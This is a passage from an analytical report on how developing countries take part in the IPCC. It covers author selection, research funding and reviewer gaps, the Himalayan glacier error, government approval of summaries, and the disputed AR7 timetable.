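Some authors think the problem starts earlier, with appointments. One coordinating lead author told the InterAcademy Council there were too many "politically correct appointments" of developing-country scientists who lacked the competence to do anything useful. This person thought such appointments were reasonable as a learning experience, but said that half the lead authors on one AR4 chapter were not competent. Hughes heard similar comments, including one that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, followed by a pause that she took to mean "and you know which half". In a more recent survey, a respondent worried that selecting for balance would lower scientific excellence, and thought universities and laboratories should correct the imbalance.

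A lead author from a developing country partly agreed. This author told the council that colleagues had made the team's developing-country members welcome, but "in reality we were out of our intellectual depth".

Some appointments probably are weak, given how some focal points choose their nominees. But the claim about the AR4 chapter is hard to reconcile with the makeup of the IPCC in those years, when less than a third of its authors came from developing countries. If half the chapter's lead authors were incompetent, several of them must have come from rich countries, unless the chapter was an unusual one, such as a chapter on Africa or Asia.

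Colleagues also struggle to tell why someone contributes little. An author who sends in two thin pages may not know the subject, or may have lacked access to the papers or time to read them. The move online in AR6 is the closest thing to a test of these two explanations, because authors who had been able to take part in person could not take part online, though their competence had not changed. The test is rough, since it relies on a few witnesses' accounts and the pandemic also disrupted people's work in other ways.

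Lack of resources does not explain everything. Faster internet would not have helped the African woman whose colleagues ignored her, or the lead author who felt out of their depth. Still, lack of time, help and access probably explains more of developing-country authors' silence than lack of ability does. Comparing authors who have similar publication records but different amounts of support would give stronger evidence.

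The complaint that some authors do very little and keep their titles is better supported. Slade and colleagues saw this in AR6 among a minority of authors, for reasons including illness, war and other work, and say it frustrated hard-working colleagues from every part of the world. All three working groups asked such authors to do more and, if that failed, to withdraw. With only four author meetings in a cycle, there was often too little time to complete this process. Some Bureau members were also wary of removing anyone because governments might complain about the balance of the team.

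Keeping inactive authors on a team maintains the number of countries represented without benefiting those countries. An inactive author from Zambia takes a place that another Zambian might have wanted. The IPCC could replace inactive authors with others from the same region after the first draft, while the new authors still have time to influence the text.

The suspicion of tokenism also hurts authors who do their share of the work. One experienced assessment author told researchers that you can never be sure whether you were invited for your expertise or to meet a diversity criterion.

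### Conduct and training

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, named the quality of participation in meetings as a priority in an interview for African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024). The IPCC introduced a code of conduct in 2018 that prohibits discrimination, harassment and abuse of authority at its meetings. Authors welcomed the code, according to Slade and colleagues, but it had no mechanism for handling formal complaints.

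That gap remained in 2025. The draft recommendations from the September expert meeting include several ways to report a problem, clear consequences, and an independent ombudsperson from outside the author teams to handle complaints. Maharaj and her co-authors also want an ombudsperson, arguing that training achieves little without one and without fairer access to resources and more transparent author selection. They also warn against complacency about the IPCC's 51% figure for AR7.

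Training in inclusive working methods began on a small scale in AR6, at Working Group I's second author meeting. Slade and colleagues say it had "some success" but give no figures. An interviewee in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* doubted that the IPCC's diversity training took enough account of people who face several disadvantages at once, and mentioned men who are not native English speakers.

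AR7 has a larger programme. In November 2025 the IPCC signed a three-year contract with the consultancy EY for sessions tied to each report, plus training for the Bureau and staff. The first session took place at the joint author meeting in Paris that December. The coordinating lead authors of the cities report had their session in Oslo in January 2026, and 46 people attended a February session for the Bureau, support units and secretariat.

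The training was well timed for the three main reports because it started at the first meeting. The cities team's leaders had their session after the team had already met twice and sent its first draft to reviewers. So far the IPCC has published dates and some attendance figures, which don't show whether anyone now behaves differently. A survey on diversity and inclusion that the IPCC commissioned, completed in July 2023, provides a baseline. Asking AR7 authors the same questions would give a first indication of whether the training had helped.

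The expert meeting also suggested that chairs ask people to speak slowly, set aside time for silent writing, take anonymous questions online, and record how long each person speaks. These steps address the problem of fast English more directly than a general course on inclusion. The IPCC counts authors by nationality but has never had a measure of active participation, and speaking times would give it a rough one. They would need careful interpretation, because an author who says little in meetings may still write half the chapter.

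### Paid help for chapter teams

The most promising new scheme funds chapter scientists, who support an author team with technical work and coordination. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, is paying for 57 early-career researchers from developing countries and economies in transition to do this job on AR7 for four years. The money covers stipends, equipment, IT and travel, according to *Global Climate Excellence*, an announcement from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste that runs the scheme with the InterAcademy Partnership.

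More than 5,000 people applied, and about one in 90 got a place. Those chosen come from 28 countries, and 53% are women. By region, 49% are from Asia, 28% from Africa, 19% from Latin America and 4% from Oceania. The number of applicants suggests that capable climate scientists are not scarce in poorer countries. Coordinating lead authors who read the applications said they had trouble making a shortlist.

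Wellcome says it aims to give coordinating lead authors from developing countries the support they need to participate fully. A lack of such support is one reason their developed-country partners have tended to lead. Whether this works will depend partly on whom the chapter scientists answer to. If a chapter scientist serves the whole team, the leader who already has an assistant at home gains a second one, and the gap in support between the two leaders stays much the same.

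Some early-career researchers who volunteered as chapter scientists in AR6 contributed as much science as lead authors, but the IPCC generally left them off the author list and out of the report's citation. Slade and colleagues want the IPCC to define the role formally and credit substantial contributions. Without that, 57 young scientists from poorer countries could do authors' work on AR7 and not be recognized for it. Fred Kucharski, a climate scientist at ICTP, expects some of them to become lead authors in later assessments. They would start that role already knowing how the IPCC works, but they would still need employers willing to give them the time.

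## Whose research is assessed, who reviews it, and whether authorship changes content

IPCC reports draw on published research, which covers some countries far more than others. Even authors with enough time and full access to journals would find far more to read about Germany than about Niger. Most draft reviewers also work in rich countries. It is less clear whether a wider mix of authors changes the content of the reports. The few studies on this find correlations, but none isolates a causal effect.

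### Who pays for research on Africa

*Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* (Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues, 2021) estimates that research on climate change in Africa received about $620 million from 1990 to 2020, or about $20 million a year for a continent with almost a fifth of the world's population. The researchers searched a database of 4.5 million research grants and read titles and abstracts to remove false hits.

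Institutions in western Europe and the United States received 78% of this money, and African institutions received 14.5% (about $89 million). Nearly all of it came from governments, mainly Britain, the United States and the European Union. These funders often require an institution from their own country to lead the project, which explains part of the split.

The figures probably understate Africa's share. Overland and colleagues counted each joint project under the country of its lead institution, so money that a British university passed to a partner in Accra counts as British. Only one of the 521 funders in the database, South Africa's National Research Foundation, is African. They think leaving out other African funders matters little, because most African governments spend so little on research.

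The money did not go mainly to the most vulnerable countries either. The correlation between research spending on a country and its score on a standard index of climate vulnerability was 0.09, close to zero. Researchers studied South Africa, Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia and Ghana most. Nigeria got comparatively little attention, although it has Africa's largest population and English is its official language.

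The AR6 report on impacts includes these findings, and the IPCC singles out Egypt and Nigeria as particularly underfunded for their populations. Overland and colleagues' count stops in 2020, the year before Britain, the largest national funder since 2016, cut its budgets for research on developing countries.

### Where the evidence on impacts is thin

Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues, in *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, mapped the research that such funding produces. They trained a language model on 2,629 hand-sorted abstracts, then used it to sort about 600,000 documents. The model identified roughly 100,000 studies of climate impacts that have already happened, though the published version gives a range of about 65,000 to 164,000.

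They compared the locations of these studies with a map of where human activity has already changed temperature or rainfall. In low-income countries, 23% of people live where the climate has changed in this way but few studies look at the effects, compared with 3% in high-income countries. Another 17% of people in low-income countries live where the climate has changed and the density of impact studies is high, compared with 81% in high-income countries.

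IPCC authors have to say how much evidence supports each finding, so they may have to write more cautiously about a poor country with few studies than about a well-studied rich one, even if the poor country has suffered at least as much damage.

Some of the gap may come from the search, because Callaghan and colleagues used Scopus and Web of Science, which leave out many local journals and government reports. They also could not check that every study concerned the same climate trend as the map, and they say their method is no substitute for expert assessment.

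### Who reviews the drafts

Reviewers can point authors to research they have missed. Experts register to review IPCC reports through a web portal, and the IPCC publishes all the comments and the authors' replies once a report is final (IPCC, 2024). Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) used these records and the lists of reviewers to study AR4 and AR5 in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*.

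| Share of expert reviewers from developing countries | AR4 | AR5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Working Group II | 18.0% | no separate figure |
| Working Group III | 12.6% | 16.9% |

About 14% of AR4's reviewers came from developing countries, half those countries' average share of authors from AR2 to AR5. Contributing authors were an even narrower group, since 90% of them in the first four reports came from industrialised countries. These less visible roles therefore did not broaden as much as the author teams did.

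Academics at western universities can often fit reviewing into their working week. Palutikof and colleagues think those in developing countries are more likely to give up their free time for it, with little recognition. Personal contacts also affect who reviews. Working Group III had 61 Dutch reviewers in AR4, when one of its co-chairs was Dutch, and 21 in AR5. The number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair. Actively recruiting reviewers evidently works, and co-chairs from developing countries could do it too if they had the staff.

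Reviewers from developing countries are most active on chapters about their own regions. They wrote about 35% of the comments on four AR4 chapters that Palutikof and colleagues examined, but roughly three quarters of the comments on the first draft of the Latin America chapter. The equivalent chapter in AR5 had only 391 comments on its first draft, and almost half came from the working group's support staff.

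Reviewers also tend to tire as they work through a chapter. About 35% of comments concern the first quarter and only 18% the last. The pages with the fewest comments include some case studies of particular places, where a reviewer who knows the area would be most useful.

Group reviews are one way to find more reviewers. From 2018 to 2021, the Association of Polar Early Career Scientists and its partners organised six group reviews with more than 600 early-career researchers from over 70 countries. A group can divide up a long chapter so that its final sections are also reviewed.

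### The Himalayan glacier error

Palutikof and colleagues concluded that the review process was fit for purpose, but several of them had helped to run the assessments they studied, and AR4 contained the IPCC's most famous mistake.

The Asia chapter of the 2007 Working Group II report stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the earth kept warming at its current rate. The larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who later described the date as speculation.

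The same passage said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. These areas match those in a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but he was writing about all glaciers outside the polar regions. His date was 2350, which somebody probably miscopied as 2035.

One reviewer pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was. Hayley Fowler, a British hydrologist, wrote that some glaciers in the Karakoram seemed to be growing and suggested papers on them. The authors replied that they could not get the papers, and they left the claim in.

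The chapter was highly representative of its region, with four coordinating lead authors from China, India, Japan and the Philippines and two review editors from Indonesia and Japan. But none of the four coordinating lead authors was a glaciologist. Working Group I had glacier specialists, and one of them, the Austrian Georg Kaser, later said he had warned about the claim in 2006.

In November 2009, India's environment ministry published a discussion paper by V. K. Raina, a former senior official at the Geological Survey of India, who saw no sign that Himalayan glaciers were retreating abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair and an Indian himself, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". It had not gone through peer review, and many glaciologists thought Raina played down the retreat, but he was right to doubt the IPCC's claim that the glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035.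 The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, after the Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley and others traced the date to its source.

The Europe chapter of the same report greatly overstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, using a figure from a Dutch government agency, so it would be wrong to blame the glacier error on the appointment of Asian authors. The glacier case shows that authors from a region do not automatically have expertise in every topic in it, and that review achieves little if authors can leave a serious objection unanswered. The passage was also in a section of case studies late in the chapter, where reviewers tend to neglect the text. Indian glacier specialists could have challenged the date in the draft, but nobody made sure that they read it.

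The InterAcademy Council's review later that year recommended changes to how authors treat comments and how review editors supervise them. Palutikof and colleagues say these recommendations have influenced later assessments. For AR6, Working Group I also asked its review editors to report sections that had received too little review.

### Reports, other languages and Indigenous knowledge

If the IPCC had banned sources from outside journals after the glacier error, it would have hurt poorer countries most, because much of what their governments and local organisations know about floods, harvests or disease is in reports that no journal has published. Publishing in a journal can also cost thousands of dollars, as Markham (2024) notes in *IPCC Must Include More Global South Scientists, Indigenous and Traditional Knowledge Holders*.

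The IPCC instead kept such sources and tightened the conditions for using them. Its procedures require authors to judge the quality of each source and to make copies of hard-to-obtain sources available to reviewers. The procedures generally rule out newspapers, magazines and blogs. A source not in English needs at least an English summary.

Authors can use more evidence under these rules, but they have to find it first. A Mozambican agriculture ministry report in Portuguese is unlikely to appear in a database search, and an author in Norway may be able to read only its English summary. Authors from the region can help if they have time to look. Journal articles are easier to use because other scientists have already checked them.

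In AR6, the IPCC began to consider non-journal literature in languages other than English, according to an article by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. But the IPCC acknowledged in its Working Group I report that many studies from developing countries were not peer-reviewed or not in English, and that many covered only one country, which made their climate information hard to compare.

Letting assessments draw on more kinds of sources, in more languages, cannot fill gaps where nobody recorded the data, such as rainfall. At the IPCC's January 2024 meeting in Istanbul, delegates from countries including the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gambia, Madagascar and Niger complained about missing or outdated data on their regions.

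Indigenous knowledge fits the rules least well, because people often pass it on through speech and practice. It usually reaches the IPCC through articles by academics, who choose what to record and how to describe it. Governments agreed in Istanbul to use diverse knowledge systems, including Indigenous and traditional knowledge, in AR7. Canada wanted a task group with Indigenous leadership to work out how to do this. Without agreed methods, each chapter team has to decide what to do when, say, Inuit hunters and biologists disagree about polar bears.

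### Do different authors write different reports?

The coverage of Indigenous peoples is one test of whether authorship affects content. Of the 309 authors and review editors working on the Working Group II report for AR5 in 2011, only nine had published on climate change and Indigenous peoples since 2000. These nine were spread over six of the 30 chapters, and none worked on the chapters on Asia, Australasia, or Central and South America. Their small number and uneven distribution suggested that the report would neglect the subject.

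Reviewers seemed unlikely to make up for it. Of 37,185 comments on the AR4 drafts, 115 concerned Indigenous peoples. The authors accepted 98 of these, so the main problem was that few reviewers raised the subject.

The finished AR5 report used words for Indigenous peoples and their knowledge about 60% more often than AR4, but it had 30 chapters to AR4's 20, so the increase per chapter was small. About two thirds of the passages contained just one relevant sentence.

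The six chapters with a specialist covered Indigenous peoples more fully on the whole. But the chapter on land and freshwater ecosystems did not mention them, despite having a specialist. The Australasia chapter, which had no specialist, mentioned them 38 times, more than any other regional chapter except the one on the polar regions. Some teams may have changed after 2011, and counting words is a crude measure of content.

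A chapter's subject could also explain both who wrote it and what it says. Anyone choosing a team to write about the Arctic would look for people who had worked with Indigenous communities, and any competent Arctic team would have to discuss those communities. A specialist probably makes some difference, especially by knowing literature that others would miss, but these figures cannot show how much.

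In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) tested authors' influence another way. Governments comment on the draft summary for policymakers before they meet to approve it, and the authors decide what to change. For the AR6 report on mitigation, Crippa and Bayer compared 3,646 comments with the countries where the authors responsible for each passage worked.

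Crippa and Bayer found that a comment was more likely to be accepted when more of the responsible authors worked in the country that sent it. The authors accepted 31% of comments on average, but 37% of those from the United States and Germany and 43% of those from Australia, all countries with many authors. Belgium and St Lucia were exceptions, with high acceptance rates despite having few or no authors.

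Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors have career reasons to please the government of the country where they work, because that government may influence research funding and appointments. They do not think that governments put pressure on authors. Authors employed by governments showed no sign of favouring their own governments, which fits the career explanation better than one based on pressure.

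Their experiment gave a different result. They asked 225 IPCC authors to judge comments that were randomly attributed to different governments, and the authors did not favour their own government. Crippa and Bayer argue that the exercise was too unlike real reviewing, where teams decide together and can justify a choice by pointing to the full report. Another possibility is that authors have no such bias, and that governments with many scientists at home get better advice on what to write.

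In either case, a government with few climate scientists working in its country is at a disadvantage before the approval meeting begins. If the authors reject its comments, it has to persuade the other delegations at the meeting to change the text.

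## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

All 195 member governments have the same formal rights at the session that approves a summary for policymakers, including those with no authors on the report. The governments that use these rights most tend to send several experienced people who can stay until the end. They include some developing countries, such as Saudi Arabia, India and China. Small island states and the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest states) usually have far fewer people to send, and they often want different things from the reports than those governments do.

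### From final draft to approved sentence

The authors draft the summary alongside the chapters. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* provide for a third round of review, after the first two, in which only governments comment on the final draft of the summary. For the special report on cities, governments have eight weeks to comment. The authors then revise the summary. Hughes notes in *Politics of approval* that delegates often receive the last version only a day or even an hour before the session opens. A ministry with its own climate scientists can review it overnight, but a delegate who has just arrived and is working alone will struggle to do so.

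The working group's co-chairs run the session, with authors advising them. Each sentence appears on a screen. Delegates ask for changes, the authors explain what the chapters can support, and the co-chairs look for wording that no government opposes. If the argument drags on, they send the sentence to a contact group, a smaller meeting usually led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates also hold informal talks, called huddles, at the side of the hall. The full session still has to agree to whatever these groups propose. The full session has interpreters, but the contact groups work in English.

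Under the IPCC's current rules, the approved summary must be consistent with the chapters. Delegates can soften a sentence, sharpen it, add a qualification or ask for an example from their region, as long as the chapters support the result. They cannot insert a finding that the chapters lack, because the authors can refuse it. The authors have much less power over deletions, because leaving out a true sentence rarely makes a summary inconsistent with the chapters. A government that dislikes a finding therefore does better to have it removed than to dispute it.

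Governments accept the chapters as a whole. After that, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024), the chapters can be changed only for minor editing or to make them consistent with the approved summary, and the IPCC has to list the consistency changes in writing.

Governments approve by consensus, which delegates commonly treat as giving each of them a veto. The written rules are looser. If governments cannot agree on a report, those that disagree can explain their views and have them recorded. Procedural questions can be decided under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow voting. Chairs hardly ever use these provisions, and some governments want to bring the rules into line with this practice. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia asked for a rule that the IPCC make all decisions, including procedural ones, by consensus, and the Netherlands opposed it, according to the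 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

The sessions are closed to the press except for the Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. Most of what outsiders know about which government asked for which change comes from the Bulletin's reporters and from authors' recollections. The IPCC's own records are little help, because governments disagree about whether the records should name speakers. Germany and France want speakers named, while Saudi Arabia has objected, and in March 2026 the dispute left the records of three sessions without approval.

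### The AR2 dispute over the value of a life

The dispute that stopped the AR2 report on the economics of climate change in 1995 began with a common method in economics, which estimates the benefit of preventing deaths from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. Where people are poorer and would each pay only $15, the total is $150,000.

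These were the two values in the chapter on the social costs of climate change, led by the British economist David Pearce. Using them to add up the damage from warming meant counting a death in Bangladesh as a tenth of a death in Britain. Because much of the expected loss of life was in poor countries, this made the total damage look smaller and the case for expensive emission cuts in rich countries look weaker.

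Aubrey Meyer, who ran a small London campaign group called the Global Commons Institute, publicised the figures and lobbied delegations against them. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments in early 1995 that India rejected valuing lives by income. At the approval session in Geneva that July, developing countries would not accept a summary based on the chapter's estimates.

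Pearce and his colleagues refused to change the chapter. They argued that they had reported what the published studies found, and that the figures measured willingness to pay, not the worth of a person. They described the method accurately, but what people will pay depends on what they have. Adding up such figures across rich and poor countries is an ethical choice that no study of spending can settle. It was also odd to ask what the victims would pay to avoid the harm when people in other countries had caused most of it.

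Governments approved a rewritten summary in Montreal in October 1995, but the chapter kept its figures. The summary stated that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add up those values across countries, and it warned that monetary estimates should not obscure the human consequences of climate change.

Developing-country governments improved the summary here. They spotted a value judgement that the authors had treated as a technical matter, and replaced it with an accurate account of the disagreement. Two of the chapter's seven authors, Amrita Achanta and the future IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri, worked at an Indian institute. Their presence had not kept the figures out, and the Indian government led the objections. Appointing a country's scientists and hearing from its government are not substitutes for each other.

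### The figures missing from the 2014 summary

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the AR5 summary on mitigation. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by the World Bank's four income levels. They showed that emissions had recently grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Delegates could not agree on the figures or the accompanying text, so they removed both.

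The resistance was largely due to timing. Under the 1992 UN climate treaty, the industrialised countries listed in Annex I are expected to act first. In 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and they argued mainly over whether to keep this division. Large emerging economies and Saudi Arabia had reason to fear that an IPCC chart of income groups would suggest a new division that gave more duties to countries like China and Brazil. They also argued that the figures drew attention away from a century of emissions by countries that industrialised early.

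Some of the authors published competing accounts in *Science* that July. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014) regarded the removal as a real loss. The treaty's two groups no longer described who emitted what, and the three writers wanted researchers to develop better ways of grouping countries even if diplomats disliked the results.

In *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha argued that how countries are grouped has political consequences, because it suggests who ought to act, and that authors should expect governments to notice. They disagreed that governments had simply suppressed inconvenient facts. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx, who headed its support unit, defended the approval process in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014). They thought facts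 and values were too entangled for scientists to settle such questions alone, and pointed out that the data were still in the longer report.

Robert Stavins, an American economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, had gone further in an April blog post titled *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* He wrote that a contact group had cut almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject, and that delegates had removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable. Many delegates also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, which he considered a conflict of interest.

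Dubash and his colleagues were right that the grouping was open to question. It applied the World Bank's classification for 2013 to emissions since 1970, so China counted as an upper-middle-income country even for decades when it was very poor. But this was a reason to add other groupings, such as one by historical emissions or emissions per person. Deleting the figures left readers with less information on every side of the argument. In 1995, by contrast, governments made the summary more informative by describing the disagreement.

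The data are still in the chapters and the technical summary, as Edenhofer and Minx said, which is enough for a specialist. But a minister who reads only the short summary, which the IPCC writes for policymakers, would not know that anything was missing.

### Fossil fuels in the AR6 synthesis

The approval of the AR6 synthesis report in Switzerland in March 2023 involved a different mix of countries. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, which relied on the Bulletin's account, reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the text. The Guardian reported at the time that a large and experienced Saudi delegation had pushed for weaker language on fossil fuels and for references to carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air.

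The opening headline of the approved summary names "unsustainable energy use" as a source of emissions but does not mention fossil fuels. Later in the summary, governments agreed to state that emissions from existing fossil fuel plants and equipment would alone exceed what the world can still emit for an even chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. This finding applies only "without additional abatement", which leaves room for carbon capture.

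This is not a contest between rich and poor countries. The three governments that EcoWatch names are those of a rich country, a large emerging economy and an oil exporter, and each had its own reasons to object. Small islands, which could lose land to rising seas, have little to gain from vaguer language about fossil fuels.

### Which delegations can influence the text

The first difficulty is that many member governments don't attend. In March 2026, 106 of the 195 members attended the IPCC's session in Bangkok. Only 89 had attended the session in Lima the previous October, as Templeton and her colleagues at the Bulletin recorded in *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Neither session had a summary to approve, and approval sessions may attract more countries. The figures also don't show how many people each country sent.

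The IPCC pays for one delegate from each developing country. When two contact groups meet at once, that delegate must choose one, and may face a fast argument in English about wording in a field they barely know. Larger delegations can send a specialist to each room and keep someone rested for the night sessions. Rich countries can afford this, as can Saudi Arabia, India and China.

Approval sessions often overrun, which favours delegations that can stay to the end. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reported that some delegations had no part in the final decisions there. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates from some developing countries and small islands had to catch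 flights home before the talks ended. A government can therefore gain influence by keeping an argument going until others leave, even if it does not intend to exclude them.

Developing countries also differ in how well prepared they are. The organisers left the AR7 timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting, so some governments with little money stayed away and others came without instructions on it. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Kenya and several others demanded that the Panel discuss it anyway, and the Panel agreed. Saudi Arabia had a detailed proposal ready, while Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that many of the absent small islands would have wanted to speak.

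A small country with a well-prepared delegation can influence IPCC sessions. In Bangkok, Antigua and Barbuda spoke on the agenda, the meeting records, the review of the IPCC's rules and the timetable, and before the next session it proposed its own timetable. St Lucia also succeeded with its written comments on the AR6 mitigation summary. Such influence probably depends on one or two officials who know the procedure well, and a country can lose it when they change jobs.

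Small islands have also influenced the IPCC through its choice of subjects. They campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in 2015 the Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to prepare a special report on that level of warming. Delegations at the 2018 approval session could dispute particular sentences, but they could not change the report's subject.

The least developed countries don't have large delegations, and most lack the small islands' long experience of acting together on climate science. In Bangkok, Malawi asked for developing countries to have more representatives at approval sessions, and Burundi asked the IPCC to translate reports into more languages and hold regional workshops.

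In Addis Ababa, governments discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, which drew on reporting by Climate Home News. That is a large increase for a body that already spends more than it takes in. But a second delegate would let a country follow two discussions at once, and would do more than most of the changes to author selection to give its government a say in the summary.

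Online sessions would cost less. Japan and The Gambia were among the countries that wanted the IPCC to consider rules for virtual or hybrid meetings. Saudi Arabia objected that connections fail and that hybrid meetings favour the rich countries that can afford to travel. The objection is fair, and it applies to author meetings too, although it also suits a country with a large delegation.

### The AR7 timetable

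Since January 2024, governments have disagreed about when to publish the three main AR7 reports. One group wants all three out before the COP33 climate conference in late 2028, while another wants to publish at least one of them later. The second global stocktake finishes at COP33, and its technical phase ends in June 2028. The Paris Agreement provides for a stocktake every five years, in which countries review their collective progress and prepare for new national targets.

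At the October 2026 session, a contact group reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan set out for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
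| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Even the faster options would deliver only the physical science report before the technical phase ends. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing everything by April 2028, but the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in a paper that he no longer considered it feasible to publish all three reports before June.

Option 3 came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it ideal. Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus also supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable. The European countries, the small islands, the least developed countries as a group and many Latin American governments are on the other side. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took positions similar to Zambia's, which combines the earlier dates with safeguards for developing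 countries.

Both camps say they are defending inclusiveness. India told the October session that its concern was the "meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities". Saudi Arabia argued that a compressed schedule would give small ministries more reviews and approval sessions at once than they could handle. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* reported that Kenya, with China's support, asked at the COP31 climate conference in November for more time and resources for scientists from developing countries.

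Supporters of the earlier dates reply that the countries most exposed to climate change need the findings when they negotiate. The least developed countries said after the October session that more delay could keep the latest science out of the stocktake. They were especially worried about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which also cover finance and the losses that climate change is already causing. A Pacific island climate envoy told Carbon Brief it was a "travesty that a handful of countries continue to delay" the reports.

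The concern about workload is reasonable, because Option 1 would require governments to approve three summaries in about five months, each after a round of written comments. An environment ministry with one climate officer could hardly do this well. But most of the governments with the smallest ministries are asking for the earlier dates, and they know their own capacity better than Saudi Arabia or India does. Exceptions include Yemen, a least developed country that supported the Saudi proposal in March.

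National interests probably explain part of the division. A stocktake without a new mitigation report would put less pressure on an oil exporter, or on a large economy that expects to burn coal for decades. The argument about workload could still be right, and these interests explain Kenya's position less well. Kenya exports almost no oil, and its demand for resources as well as time addresses a problem that authors from developing countries have described.

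The dispute has also blocked measures that would help make approval sessions more inclusive. Governments did not adopt the proposal for a second funded delegate because they could not agree on the budget or the timetable that its cost depended on. Those who want more inclusive sessions could ask governments to decide on that proposal separately from the timetable.

After the October session, nearly 120 of the 664 AR7 authors wrote in an open letter that they would keep working, and that an assessment published after the decisions it should inform could not serve its purpose. The letter shows that a substantial group of authors opposes delay, but not what the more than 500 who did not sign think.

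Governments resumed the session online in early December 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that they agreed on a budget for 2027, which kept the work from stopping at the end of the year, but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea called the agreement encouraging. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said the IPCC's announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

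The postponement helps the countries that want later dates. Skea warned in April that all three reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026, and they have now missed that deadline. If he was right, about a dozen governments have got much of what they wanted without persuading anyone, because the timetable requires consensus and failing to reach it delays the reports.

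### Whether approval is worth its costs

Governments that have approved every sentence of a summary cannot easily claim later that foreign scientists imposed its conclusions on them. Bert Bolin worried about this objection in the 1980s. It matters most for countries with few authors, whose governments have little other reason to feel that a report is theirs. Line-by-line approval can also produce strong statements. In 2021 governments, including those of the oil exporters, approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

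However, governments that approve a summary may still refuse to endorse the report. In December 2018, two months after approving the summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report.

In the most thorough comparison of draft and approved summaries, Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that the text generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessment reports. It shrank where governments failed to agree on politically sensitive subjects. In the one summary they followed through every stage, most changes came before the approval session opened, when the summary's authors responded to written comments. Those revisions mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates put more weight on policy relevance, a fuller range of examples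 and the finer points of expert judgement.

These results count against the idea that diplomats routinely strip the summaries of substance. They also suggest that written comments matter more than the drama of the final night implies. A government that can afford only one good adviser might gain more by having that person write comments from the capital than by flying them to the session.

But length is a poor measure of dilution. A summary can grow by a third because governments add caveats, and deleting one figure can matter more than adding pages of examples. Several of the researchers had also helped to run the AR5 report on impacts, so they had reason to defend the process they were judging.

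The cases suggest that approval weakens the summaries most on a few subjects, mainly who is responsible for emissions, who should pay and what should happen to fossil fuels. Physical findings remain fairly intact. Poor and vulnerable countries have a great deal at stake in those subjects, but the governments best placed to delete text on them are large emitters, both rich and developing.

Chairs could use the rule on recording dissent more often. If one or two governments opposed an accurate sentence, the summary could keep it and name them in a footnote. Objecting would then expose a government to public criticism, and small delegations could no longer lose a finding merely because others kept negotiating later into the night. Governments named in footnotes might feel less bound by the rest of the summary, which would weaken the main argument for having them approve it. That risk is probably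 worth taking for a finding as important as which countries' emissions are growing.

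## Who advises the UN on disaster risk

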